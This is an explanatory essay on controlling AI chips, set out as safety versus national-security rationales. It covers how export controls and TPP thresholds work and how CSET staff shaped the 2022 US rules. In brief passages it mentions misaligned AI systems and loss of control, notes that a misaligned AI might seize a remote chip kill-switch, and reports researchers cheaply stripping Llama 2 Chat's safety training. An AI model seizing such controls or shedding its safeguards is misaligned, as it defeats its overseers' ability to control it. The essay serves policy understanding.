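# Safety rationales and national-security rationales for controlling AI compute

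## What is AI compute, and how can a government control it?

AI compute is the processing power that people use to train and run artificial intelligence systems. It comes from specialised chips, often thousands at a time, in data centres that use large amounts of electricity. The most capable AI systems need a great deal of compute, and chips are physical goods that companies have to manufacture, ship and install, so a government can influence AI by controlling chips. The United States has done this since October 2022, when it began to require licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, citing national security. People who feared that AI might cause a catastrophe no matter which country built it also wanted governments to control chips, but they wanted somewhat different rules.

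### What the chips do

Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed them to draw images for games, which largely means doing the same simple calculation for many pixels at once. Neural networks, the technology behind current AI, require similar work. A neural network stores what it has learned as a long list of numbers called weights. To produce an answer, a computer repeatedly multiplies grids of numbers by those weights and adds up the results.

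The chip does this with multiply-accumulate units, each of which performs one multiplication and one addition per tick of the chip's clock. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that a GPU outperforms an ordinary processor at AI because it runs so many of these operations in parallel. In 2017 Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, added blocks called Tensor Cores, which process small grids of numbers whole. In a single tick, the first version could multiply two four-by-four grids and add a third, which takes 64 multiply-accumulate operations. Nvidia also added hardware for 16-bit numbers, which are shorter than the 64-bit numbers scientific computing often uses. Shorter numbers are less exact, but the chip processes them faster and they take up less memory.

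Developers use the chips at two stages. In training, they feed a model large amounts of text, images or other data and adjust its weights to improve its output. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the most compute-intensive part of building a model. The amount needed depends on the number of weights, the amount of data and how many times the developer goes through it. People measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a very large run might take 10^26. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a single H100 would need about 3,200 years for that run. Ten thousand would need about 117 days at peak speed, and longer in practice because no data centre keeps its chips at that speed.

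The second stage is running the finished model, which engineers call inference or deployment. Each answer takes very little computation compared with training, but a company may run many copies of the model at once for its customers, so the total can be large. The same chips can be used for both stages, though not equally well. According to IFP, a think tank in Washington, the H100 and the later H200 contain the same processor, but the H200 has more and faster memory, which makes it better at inference. A rule based only on arithmetic speed will therefore treat the two chips the same.

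Very few firms can make such chips, because each step needs equipment and know-how that took decades to build up. Nvidia designs most of them but owns no factories. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them using a process that it tailors to Nvidia's designs. It prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds. Other bottlenecks get less attention. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide by Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), names Synopsys and Cadence, which make software for laying out chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which together held practically the whole market for high-bandwidth memory in 2023. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that AMD and Intel have narrowed Nvidia's lead in performance, but not by enough to shift the market.

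Sastry and colleagues think compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI, in large part because a chip can be in only one place, while anyone can copy data, an algorithm or a trained model at almost no cost. An owner can refuse to hand over a chip, an inspector can count it, and a big cluster of chips is hard to hide because of the power it uses. Sastry and colleagues also note that governing compute has limits, since better algorithms let a developer get more out of the same chips, and some dangerous systems, such as narrow models for military use, may need little compute.

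### How an export control works

An export control is a legal limit on sending a product, software or know-how to certain places, people or uses without a licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and administers the controls on AI chips. These controls still apply after a chip leaves the country, so a company abroad that resells an American chip may need a licence from BIS.

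Suppose that a German distributor wants to sell H100 servers to a company in Norway, and that the Norwegian company has a parent in Shanghai. The distributor has to begin by classifying the goods. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a code, and the code for advanced AI chips is 3A090. (Computers that contain them have their own code, 4A090.)

BIS decides whether a chip belongs under 3A090 mainly by its total processing performance, or TPP. To work out the TPP, take the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second and multiply it by the length, in bits, of the numbers it is working on:

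TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

TPP multiplies operations per second by number length because a chip does fewer operations per second on longer numbers. Without this step, the score would depend on the kind of number used. In arthurchiao.art's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (2023), for example, 150 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 75 trillion on 32-bit numbers both give a TPP of 2,400.

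For the H100, Glenn Lockwood does most of the arithmetic in *peak FLOPS*, a note on his website:

- One tensor core performs 512 combined multiply-and-add steps per tick. Each step counts as two operations, which makes 1,024.
- The chip has 132 processor blocks with four tensor cores each, so 528 cores and 540,672 operations per tick.
- The clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second, which gives about 989 trillion operations a second.
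- Those are operations on 16-bit numbers, and 989 × 16 is about 15,800.

People usually round this to 16,000. Nvidia also advertises twice the speed for calculations in which half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. The chip does no more arithmetic in that case, and TPP doesn't count the doubling.

A chip can fall under the controls with a TPP as low as 1,600 if it also has a high performance density, meaning its TPP divided by the area of the silicon. BIS added the density test in October 2023 to cover chips that are small but just as efficient as the big ones. By IFP's count, the H100 and H200, with a TPP of around 16,000, exceed the 1,600 threshold almost tenfold. Nvidia designed the H20 specifically to comply with the rules. In 2023 arthurchiao.art reported a rumoured specification for it of 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That gives a TPP of 2,368, just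 under 2,400, which was one of the thresholds for chips of medium density.

Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's best data-centre chips double their speed on 16-bit numbers roughly every 1.43 years, so buyers who must stay below a fixed line fall further behind each year unless BIS moves it. The same researchers put the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6 times, and calculate that a recent change in the American rules could shrink it to 3.54 times.

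The German distributor now knows that the servers are controlled items and next has to check their destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important one here is Country Group D:5. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* defines it as the countries under a US arms embargo. If the supplement's table differs from the State Department's list of embargoes, the State Department's list takes precedence. The group has 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to a TechCrunch count reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The chip rules treat Macau the same way, although it is not in D:5.

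Norway is not in D:5 either, but the sale still needs a licence. The rules also apply to any company, anywhere in the world, if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that, before the latest changes, exporters needed a licence to send advanced GPUs to about 40 countries, or to companies anywhere with a D:5 or Macau parent. In November 2026 BIS added five more countries and a rule on remote access, in which a customer uses chips over a network without ever taking possession of them.

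The distributor must also check the buyer's name against the Entity List, a published list of companies and organisations for which BIS requires a licence because of who they are. BIS can add names quickly. CSIS reports that BIS added 140 companies in one round in 2024, including several it suspected of working with the Chinese electronics firm Huawei. But the list works only for names on it. Corporate ownership in China is often hard to trace from outside, and some Huawei affiliates operated for a time with few restrictions because they passed for independent firms.

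If any of these checks shows that a licence is required, the distributor applies to BIS, which reviews the application under a previously announced policy. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a presumption of denial for AI chips going to D:5 countries and Macau, meaning that BIS refuses the licence unless the applicant shows good reason to grant it. It set a presumption of approval for most other destinations, but the Norwegian buyer would not have qualified because its parent is in Shanghai. BIS has since revised the policy.

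Much of the work of applying the controls falls on companies, because many of the rules depend on what a seller knows about the final user. BIS publishes "red flags", warning signs that should make a seller look harder at a customer. This is a burden, and one commenter complained to BIS that only a small group of specialists could understand the controls. BIS disagreed but simplified the text of 3A090. Smugglers can also exploit this reliance on sellers, and CSIS mentions illegal bulk orders worth more than $100 million.

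### Chips that never touch American soil

So far the distributor's chips have been American goods. But TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and a foreign firm could have its own chips made there and sell them to China without any of the business passing through the United States. BIS uses the foreign direct product rule to control such sales. The rule applies American law to goods made abroad if their makers used certain American technology.

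The advanced-chip version of BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* covers a chip only if it meets two tests, one of which concerns how it was made. The chip must either be the direct product of listed American software or technology, such as a design program, or come from a factory where an essential piece of equipment is the product of American technology. Testing machines count as essential equipment. Because the big suppliers of design software and of several kinds of factory machinery are American, it is hard to make an advanced chip anywhere without meeting this test.

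The other test concerns where the chip is going. The 2024 text covered a long list of countries, plus companies anywhere with a parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The scope is now worldwide, and BIS kept it so in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip that meets both tests becomes subject to the same checks as one from California, which cover what it is, where it is going, who wants it and what for. It does not automatically need a licence.

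### Three reasons to control compute, or to sell it

Officials and researchers give three different reasons for what they want done with AI chips.

The safety rationale for controlling compute is to lower the chance of a catastrophe from AI, whoever builds the AI. An international register of AI chips, an idea that Sastry and colleagues examine, would fit this rationale because it could cover data centres in both Texas and Beijing.

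The national-security rationale for controlling compute is to keep a state and its allies ahead of their rivals and to stop those rivals from using compute for military purposes. In 2023, for example, BIS wrote that its rules would restrict China's ability to obtain technology for modernising its military.

The commercial rationale is to sell chips widely so that the world comes to depend on American technology. In its press release on the November 2026 rule, BIS (2026) said it was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" as well as protecting national security.

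The United States based its controls mainly on the national-security rationale, which leaves three questions. Does a policy meant to keep one country ahead also make a catastrophe less likely? Does it help or hinder an agreement on compute between the United States and China? Who gains power when one government decides who may buy the chips?

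## How do the safety case and the national-security case differ?

The safety case for controlling compute is based on fear of what an AI system might do, whoever owns it, while the national-security case is based on fear of what a rival state might do with one. People who make either case want a government to be able to withhold chips, and many hold some of each view. But the two arguments lead to different conclusions in particular situations.

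### The safety case

In its plainest form the argument goes like this:

1. People could cause a catastrophe with very capable AI, or lose control of it.
2. The danger depends on how carefully people build and use a system, and only indirectly on which country they live in.
3. Some of the harm would be so large that nobody could pay for it afterwards, so governments have to act beforehand.
4. Building the most capable systems takes a great deal of compute, which governments can find, count and withhold.
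5. Therefore governments should use compute to find dangerous projects and stop them, at home as well as abroad.

Most of the material for these steps comes from Sastry and colleagues. They list dangers including biological weapons, mass surveillance and AI systems that cause harm because their goals differ from what their makers intended. They think that mismanaging such risks could lead to human extinction. They note that policymakers usually prefer to fine people after the fact. Sastry and colleagues would reserve advance controls for harms too big for that to work.

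Control over compute could let a government see who is training large systems, for instance by requiring cloud companies to report their biggest customers. It could also let officials steer chips towards useful work, such as defences against cyberattacks, or slow the whole field down. In one design, a government or group of governments would buy most of the best chips at market price and release them gradually, reviewing the evidence every six months or so. If AI was moving too fast for society to adapt, it might fill half of each order and hold back the rest for at least another six months. Companies would keep the chips they already had, so progress would slow but not reverse.

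The remaining power is enforcement, and some proposals for it involve changing the chips themselves. Engineers might, for example, build chips that start a very large training run only after several parties have signed it with cryptographic keys. Nuclear weapons have comparable locks, called permissive action links, which take more than one authorised person to open. Sastry and colleagues call the hardware ideas highly speculative and disagree among themselves about which of their proposals would be desirable.

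The fourth premise, about compute, is the weakest. AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a thousandth of a 10^26 run. Researchers with $200 and a single GPU removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had released for anyone to download. Because algorithms improve, the compute needed for any given ability also falls every year. So control over compute can delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but it probably can't prevent it, and the value of the delay depends on how people use it. Sastry and colleagues want governments to use the time to build defences.

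Sastry and colleagues also worry about who would hold these powers. A company could lobby regulators for rules that keep its competitors out. A government could use cloud providers' reports to pry into private work, and rulers have used centralised power to suppress dissent before. Requiring several parties to approve a training run stops any one of them from launching it alone, but it also lets each of them block work that would benefit everyone. Hackers or a misaligned AI system might take over a remote switch that turns chips off. Societies rarely let policymakers set the pace of an entire technical field, and the paper leaves open whether doing so would be wise.

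Their main safeguard is to exempt ordinary computing from controls. They estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than one in 400,000 of the chips made in 2022. They also want courts to be able to review decisions, and regulators to reassess their thresholds at least once a year.

### The national-security case

The other argument also has five steps:

1. Advanced AI will add a great deal to military and economic power.
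2. A rival state would use that power against the United States or its allies.
3. An early lead grows, because the country with better AI can use it to speed up research, including research on AI.
4. The United States and its allies control the supply of the best chips, and the rival cannot soon replace them.
5. Therefore the United States should deny the rival those chips and keep its lead for as long as it can.

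If military use were the only concern, the United States might only need to keep chips away from weapons laboratories and the companies that serve them. But the same servers can run a shopping site or a weapons simulation, and an exporter on another continent can't tell which they are running. So a government that takes the military threat seriously tends to restrict chip exports to a whole country.

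The claim that a lead in AI grows over time supports broad controls even without a particular military use in mind. According to a December 2024 article from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, the clearest statement of this view was a memo from that June by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner expected breakthroughs within a few years that could greatly speed up science and greatly shift the balance of power. He therefore wanted the most important data centres on American soil, or at least beyond the reach of governments that might seize them or let spies in.

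A lead in AI could compound. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead when its AI systems become good enough to double the speed of research. Over the next year, American researchers do what would once have taken two years, while Chinese researchers do one year's work, so the gap grows from 12 months of work to 24. China then builds equally good systems and doubles its own speed. It is still 12 months behind by the calendar, but the difference in what the two countries can do has grown. For the argument to succeed, the United States has to turn that difference into a decisive advantage before China copies or rediscovers what it needs.

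Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. If breakthroughs come soon and suddenly, a lead of even a few months could matter enormously. People who want to sell chips widely tend to think AI will take decades to spread through the economy, in which case a short lead matters little and lost sales are costly. They also doubt that the rival will stay dependent. American controls on commercial satellites may have helped foreign space industries grow, and the Carnegie Endowment article repeats the worry that chip controls could do the same. Supporters of control replied in 2024 that China could not yet make enough advanced chips even for itself. That was true at the time, but China was spending billions of dollars to change it.

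### Five points of comparison

| Question | Safety case | National-security case |
|---|---|---|
| Whom should the control restrict? | Anyone doing something dangerous with a lot of compute | Rival states and firms with ties to them |
| Does the restricting state bind itself? | Yes | Rarely, and mostly to stop leaks |
| What counts as success? | No catastrophe, wherever the AI comes from | A lasting lead, and a rival military without the best chips |
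| When should the control end? | When the risk falls, or chips stop being a useful way to manage it | When the rivalry ends, or the rival can make its own chips |
| Is an equal agreement welcome? | Yes, if each side can check on the other | Usually not, since the side that is ahead gives up more |

Real policies don't fit the table neatly. Sastry and colleagues think export controls are based on who the user is partly because governments can't reliably monitor how people use a chip after it leaves the country. These controls also block harmless research, and researchers from restricted countries may feel that the United States is targeting them personally. Even a government motivated by safety could therefore adopt a rule based on users, because it can't enforce a better one based on use.

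The two cases also differ only in degree on whether the United States should restrict its own companies. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, fits the safety case. It required American companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests, although they did not have to ask permission. National-security hawks also support restricting American companies, but their concern is technology that could get out and benefit China. Republicans in Congress helped lead bills that would stop companies from publishing the weights of advanced models, arguing that Chinese developers could download them.

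The clearest difference between the two cases is their standard for success. If China fell three years behind and an American company then built a system it could not control, the policy would have succeeded on national-security grounds but failed on safety grounds. If China caught up, but developers in both countries tested their systems carefully and nothing terrible happened, the reverse would be true.

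The two cases differ on when a control should end. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called for "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, which doesn't specify when the lead is big enough. A safety control can end in principle, since officials can ask each year whether the systems above a threshold are still dangerous, though a regulator is unlikely to give up its powers that easily.

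### Where they coincide

Under both the safety case and the national-security case, it is dangerous for a terrorist group to have a model that can design a virus, or for a state to train a very capable system and guard it badly. Both also give reasons to want only a few countries at the frontier. Sastry and colleagues note that if many states have large amounts of compute, agreeing on responsible use becomes harder, whichever states they are. The Carnegie Endowment article describes a similar argument in Washington, where some people fear that a race among three or four powers would leave each less room for testing than a race between two.

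Silicon Ranch's blog post *Export Controls Are AI Safety* argues that export controls are a form of AI safety because they reduce the number of actors with powerful AI, and more such actors means more risk of catastrophe. The post replies to Zilan Qian, who thinks that calling the controls safety damages cooperation with China. Silicon Ranch accepts part of her complaint, because people may agree that only a few should control powerful AI and still disagree about who those few should be. A Chinese researcher has no reason to assume that it should be the Americans. I think this concession matters more than the post allows, because whether other countries cooperate with the controls or work around them depends on who those few are.

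Both camps also talk about buying time. Safety advocates want it for testing and building defences, while hawks may want to get further ahead, which uses up the time as fast as the controls create it. Some people try to combine the two aims. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that an alliance of democracies build a lead and then bargain from it. That can serve safety if the leader eventually slows down or bargains, and if denying chips to the rival hasn't made everyone speed up.

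### Four cases

If a Chinese cloud firm orders H200 chips, the size of the order matters a great deal on the safety view. Five hundred H200s would take more than six years at peak speed to complete a run of 10^26 operations, while ten thousand could finish it in about 13 months at a realistic 30% of peak. A safety advocate might accept the smaller order but ask questions about the larger one, including whether the firm would report large jobs and whether anyone could check. Since nobody could reliably check after delivery, the advocate might well refuse the larger order.

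A national-security hawk would care less about the size of any one computing job. Five hundred chips still add to China's total, and they could run finished models for the army even if they never trained a large one. Silicon Ranch suggests a compromise in which the United States restricts chip sales but gives Chinese companies broad cloud access, with some monitoring for dangerous work. This suits the safety case quite well but the national-security case badly, because Chinese developers would still get the compute.

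**A very large training run in Texas with no safety plan.** Here a safety advocate would want the government to step in. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out how that might work. A company would have to tell the government about a planned run, and later on might have to submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, as the operators of nuclear power plants do. A company that refused would not be allowed to build up the chips it needed. (Belfield is also one of the co-authors of the paper by Sastry and colleagues.)

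For a hawk, the run adds to the American lead. The missing safety plan would matter mainly if security were also poor, because Chinese spies could then steal the weights. That was a reasonable fear in 2024. Belfield cites a scale of five security levels from RAND, a research organisation, and writes that no AI company had yet reached the third, at which it would be likely to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. A hawk who looked only at the race with China would ask for better security and let the run go ahead. One who also counted accidents at home as a national-security concern would end up close to the safety advocate.

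**Chips for a Swiss university.** Both cases would probably allow this. Sastry and colleagues estimated that renting enough compute for a training run of 10^26 operations cost $100 million or more in early 2024. (Their assumptions, $5.60 an hour for an H100 at 30% of peak speed, give about $520 million.) No university lab would spend that much, and Sastry and colleagues would exempt small users altogether. Under the agreement Belfield proposes, though, Switzerland, like any other state, could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI.

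The hawk asks about loyalty and leaks. Under a strategy of strict control, the Carnegie Endowment article puts the other four members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) in the trusted group, probably along with treaty allies such as Japan and the Netherlands, and perhaps other advanced democracies. Switzerland, which is neutral, falls in that last, uncertain category. If the university shared a laboratory with a Chinese institute, a hawk might refuse it even a small cluster for cancer research, which a safety advocate would not object to.

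Suppose the US and China agreed to the same limit, banning training runs above 10^27 operations. A safety advocate would welcome this if each side could verify it, partly because a country that slows down alone may achieve little while its competitors carry on. Sastry and colleagues think a rule binding everyone would solve that problem, but they doubt that rival blocs would agree on one. The two governments would also have to lower the limit over time, because better algorithms would let developers build more capable systems below it.

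A national-security hawk would object that an equal ceiling on training compute would hold back American companies first and let Chinese ones catch up, because the United States has far more compute. If China cheated, the United States would have given up its lead for nothing. This objection is serious, but it is weaker if the American lead is going to shrink anyway, since a country gets better terms while it is ahead. The United States could also keep some of its advantage under such a deal, because companies use most AI compute to run finished models, which a ceiling on training would not limit.

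### An attempt to hold both

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) try to combine the two rationales in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect it to matter so much for military and economic power that no state could safely let a rival be the only one to have it.

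Hendrycks and colleagues propose a strategy with three parts. States should keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, which both camps want. They should use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces, which is what hawks want. And they should rely on a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

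MAIM works through the threat of sabotage. If one state sought dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would fear for their survival and try to wreck the project. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* says they would likely use cyberattacks on data centres, or even physical strikes on the chips and power supplies used for training. Each state knows this and so holds back. The American government would be as exposed to sabotage as the Chinese one, which makes MAIM quite different from a policy of staying as far ahead as possible. Hendrycks and colleagues reject an American monopoly because it would provoke such attacks. They also reject a voluntary moratorium because a state could break it and no one could stop it.

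Critics mostly object that deterrence needs a line that both sides can see. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risk of superintelligence, agrees with the basic picture of the rivalry but finds the red lines for AI development unclear and impossible to monitor. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also argues that Hendrycks and colleagues underestimate the difficulty of monitoring. While a missile test is easy to detect, a data centre training a superintelligence may look from outside much like one training a better chatbot, and the decisive advance might be an algorithm that takes up no extra space. A rival could therefore miss the real danger or bomb a harmless project.

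Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that superpowers will act to stop a rival from turning an AI lead into permanent dominance. They will probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so it is sensible to add measures that make the threats more stable. This is a good answer to people who think MAIM would create the danger, but a weaker one to MIRI, because a state that expects sabotage still can't see what its rival is building. The original paper proposes inspections and more transparency, which would help, but a rival has to let the inspectors in. If it does, the two states are close to the kind of verified agreement that safety advocates wanted to begin with. Hendrycks and colleagues also allow for that outcome, as a slow path to superintelligence supervised by several countries.

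## How did an idea about catastrophic risk become a policy aimed at China?

Several of the officials who designed the American chip controls came from a think tank whose main funder feared a catastrophe from AI. They brought the idea that compute largely determines how capable AI becomes. But the controls they wrote were meant to give the United States a long lead over China, and the government justified them by citing China's weapons and human-rights abuses. In 2025 a new administration began letting Nvidia sell China chips that earlier decisions had blocked, in return for a share of the revenue.

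### The think tank at Georgetown

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that mostly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, recommended a $55 million grant to Georgetown University in Washington. The money would launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank to advise the government on new technologies, starting with AI. The foundation's public note on the grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, appears under the heading "Potential Risks from Advanced AI".

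In that note, Open Philanthropy agreed with *Technology Roulette*, a report by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, that national-security officials think too much about technological superiority. A country that is far ahead can still have accidents, or suffer what Danzig called emergent effects, which come from a whole system rather than any single part. His example was the First World War. Open Philanthropy thought that some of the worst risks from advanced AI, including arms races, were of these kinds, and that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make them much worse.

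Open Philanthropy funded CSET, a think tank on national security, because it expected governments to intervene in AI eventually and wanted them to have advisers who understood AI accidents and whom military and intelligence officials would listen to. Jason Matheny, CSET's first head, had run IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research organisation. Open Philanthropy consulted defence and intelligence officials, found that they respected him, and judged him unusually attentive to the dangers of new technology. His founding team included a former CIA China analyst and a former Pentagon cyber official. It also included Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing, and Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown academic who wrote about hacking and statecraft.

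Open Philanthropy also noted that CSET might bring on regulation too early by drawing officials' attention to AI, and said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left for the White House in early 2021, and that August Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.9 million for CSET. According to CSET, the new money took its funding for 2019 to 2025 above $100 million.

### What the chip papers recommended

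CSET's researchers began studying chips almost immediately. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, identified lithography machines as China's weakest point in the supply chain, because only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the essential ones. Two months later, Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, saw substantial security risks if democracies lost their lead in AI, but called export controls a complicated tool that needs careful balancing.

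Researchers concerned with the long-term risks of AI were already writing in these terms elsewhere. Allan Dafoe ran the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, where Toner had been an affiliate. He and two colleagues wrote *Export Controls in the Age of AI* for *War on the Rocks*, a website for people who work in defence. The article opens by discussing how America can keep its technological advantage (Leung, Fischer and Dafoe 2019).

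Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, a paper from the Brookings Institution, gave the fullest version of the plan. The argument goes in steps:

1. A factory for the best chips costs more than $10 billion, and equipment can account for as much as 80% of the cost of building one.
2. Three countries (the United States, Japan and the Netherlands) have over 90% of the market for that equipment. China makes about 2%.
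3. If those three refuse to sell, China can't build advanced factories, and the ones it has will close as their machines wear out.
4. The world will still want as many chips, so the lost production moves to Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and the equipment makers sell their machines there.

Khan and Flynn estimated that the controls would cut China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity from 15.2% to 10.6%. When they gave more weight to advanced chips, the estimated drop was from 3% to 0.2%.

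They recommended, however, that democracies keep selling China the chips themselves for peaceful commercial use and refuse only its military and surveillance agencies. Continued sales would keep China dependent on foreign chips, which democracies could withhold when China abused human rights or threatened its neighbours, whereas a ban would give China's own factories a captive market. CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* likewise combines a ban on advanced equipment with targeted controls on chips.

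The safety rationale does appear in this work. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* argued that by controlling the production of advanced chips, the United States and its allies could ensure that people develop AI and similar technologies "safely and ethically". This joins the two rationales by assuming that democratic governments would use their control for safety, although they could also use the chips to develop AI faster. The foundation had doubted that assumption in its note.

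In *The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy*, Buchanan (2020) summed up modern AI in one sentence, saying that computing power runs algorithms that learn from data. Officials at the time worried mostly about data, which China was thought to have more of. Buchanan wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that summer that they should look instead at computing power, which CSET called "often overlooked". He had new evidence from OpenAI, where early in 2020 Dario Amodei and colleagues had published what became known as the scaling laws. These describe how language models improve predictably as developers use more compute. In May OpenAI presented GPT-3, which was much larger and much better than earlier models.

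### Into the White House

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gave these ideas official standing. Eric Schmidt chaired the commission, which Congress had created in 2018, and Matheny was a member. In its final report in March 2021, the commission urged the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips and to work with the Dutch and the Japanese to keep the best lithography machines out of Chinese factories.

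By then the new administration was hiring, and Matheny took a senior post on technology and national security. Tarun Chhabra, a former fellow at Brookings and CSET, became senior director for technology on the National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and military policy. Khan and Buchanan also joined the White House. In *Jake Sullivan*, an interview in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, Sullivan recalls that he created the council's technology directorate because he expected the overlap of technology and security to define the period.

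In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, from late 2025, Buchanan names himself, Chhabra, Khan, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins as the people who arrived in 2021 convinced that compute mattered. Most of Washington was busy with the pandemic, then Afghanistan, then Ukraine. Sullivan and other senior staff listened, but it took until 2022 to get the rest of the government to agree. Buchanan recalls someone at one meeting telling "Professor Buchanan" that he had worked out the theory, but they were there to do the practice.

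Buchanan thinks some of that resistance was fair, since the group's proposal would cut off a country of more than a billion people from an important technology and cost a very large American company a lot of money. He and Sullivan are describing their own success, so they have little reason to play down how early they saw what was coming. But the papers of 2019 and 2020 support their account on the main point, because Khan, Flynn and Buchanan published the argument before any of the controls existed.

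### Sullivan's speech

On 1 September 2022, news came out that the US government had stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes weeks of confusion and criticism that followed because nobody outside government could yet see the whole policy.

Sullivan explained the thinking two weeks later at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to carry on the commission's work. He said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", in which being a couple of generations ahead was enough. For "foundational" technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it should now keep "as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). This went further than the commission, which had asked for a two-generation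 lead eighteen months earlier.

AI was one item on Sullivan's list, next to quantum computing, biotechnology and clean energy. His reasons were economic growth, military power and a rival "determined to overtake" the United States, and he said nothing about accidents or loss of control. He said sanctions had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment, and concluded that export controls could wear an enemy down as well as deny it technology. When he explained why computing mattered, he credited advances in hardware, algorithms and large datasets, which are the three parts of Buchanan's triad. Plenty of people described AI that way by 2022, so the overlap alone is weak evidence of Buchanan's influence, but Buchanan was on Sullivan's staff.

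Chhabra repeated the message on 30 September, saying in a public conversation that the United States needed to "extend absolute advantage" (transcript in Brookings' *Global China*, 2022). He said controls should cover only technology that was hard for China to copy and that firms in other countries could not supply instead. Kevin Wolf, who had run export controls at the Commerce Department under President Obama, called the speech "a transformational document" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*.

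### The October 2022 rule

The rule BIS issued on 7 October required licences to sell China the fastest AI chips and restricted chipmaking equipment and parts for Chinese supercomputers. BIS said China used these technologies to speed up military planning, commit human-rights abuses, and build advanced military systems, including weapons of mass destruction.

The rule went well beyond what Khan and Flynn had recommended on chips in 2020, because it covered every buyer in China and they had wanted sales to commercial buyers to continue. The United States moved more slowly on chipmaking equipment, which they had prioritized. It controlled its own companies' machines but negotiated with the Dutch and the Japanese over theirs. Buchanan says the alternative was to ban the equipment outright under the foreign direct product rule, as the government had done with chips. His interviewer pointed out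 that China's imports of the equipment had about doubled after the controls began.

Buchanan says the scaling laws and GPT-3 convinced him and his colleagues, but in public they made the case for the controls by talking about nuclear weapons and codebreaking. He insists that the public case was all true, and says the controls were sensible even for somebody who doesn't believe in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a person can.

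The technical details suggest that AI mattered a great deal. Scientists who simulate nuclear explosions mostly use 64-bit numbers, and the United States already had a measure suited to that work, adjusted peak performance, which counts only operations on numbers at least that long. For its new chip threshold, BIS chose a measure that also counts operations on shorter numbers. An H100 scores about 15,800 on 16-bit numbers but only about 4,300 on 64-bit ones, so the new measure singles out chips that are good at neural networks. The rule also had a separate part for supercomputers, based on 64-bit and 32-bit speed. BIS therefore chose to restrict AI chips as well, when it could have restricted weapons simulation without affecting most of them.

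After he left office, Sullivan confirmed in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* that even before ChatGPT his team was convinced that AI would transform almost everything and that compute was central to an advantage in it. He denied that "as large of a lead as possible" meant cutting China off in general. His other slogan, "small yard, high fence", meant strict controls on a few technologies and free trade in the rest, partly to keep China from retaliating too strongly. China could still buy chips for games and consumer electronics.

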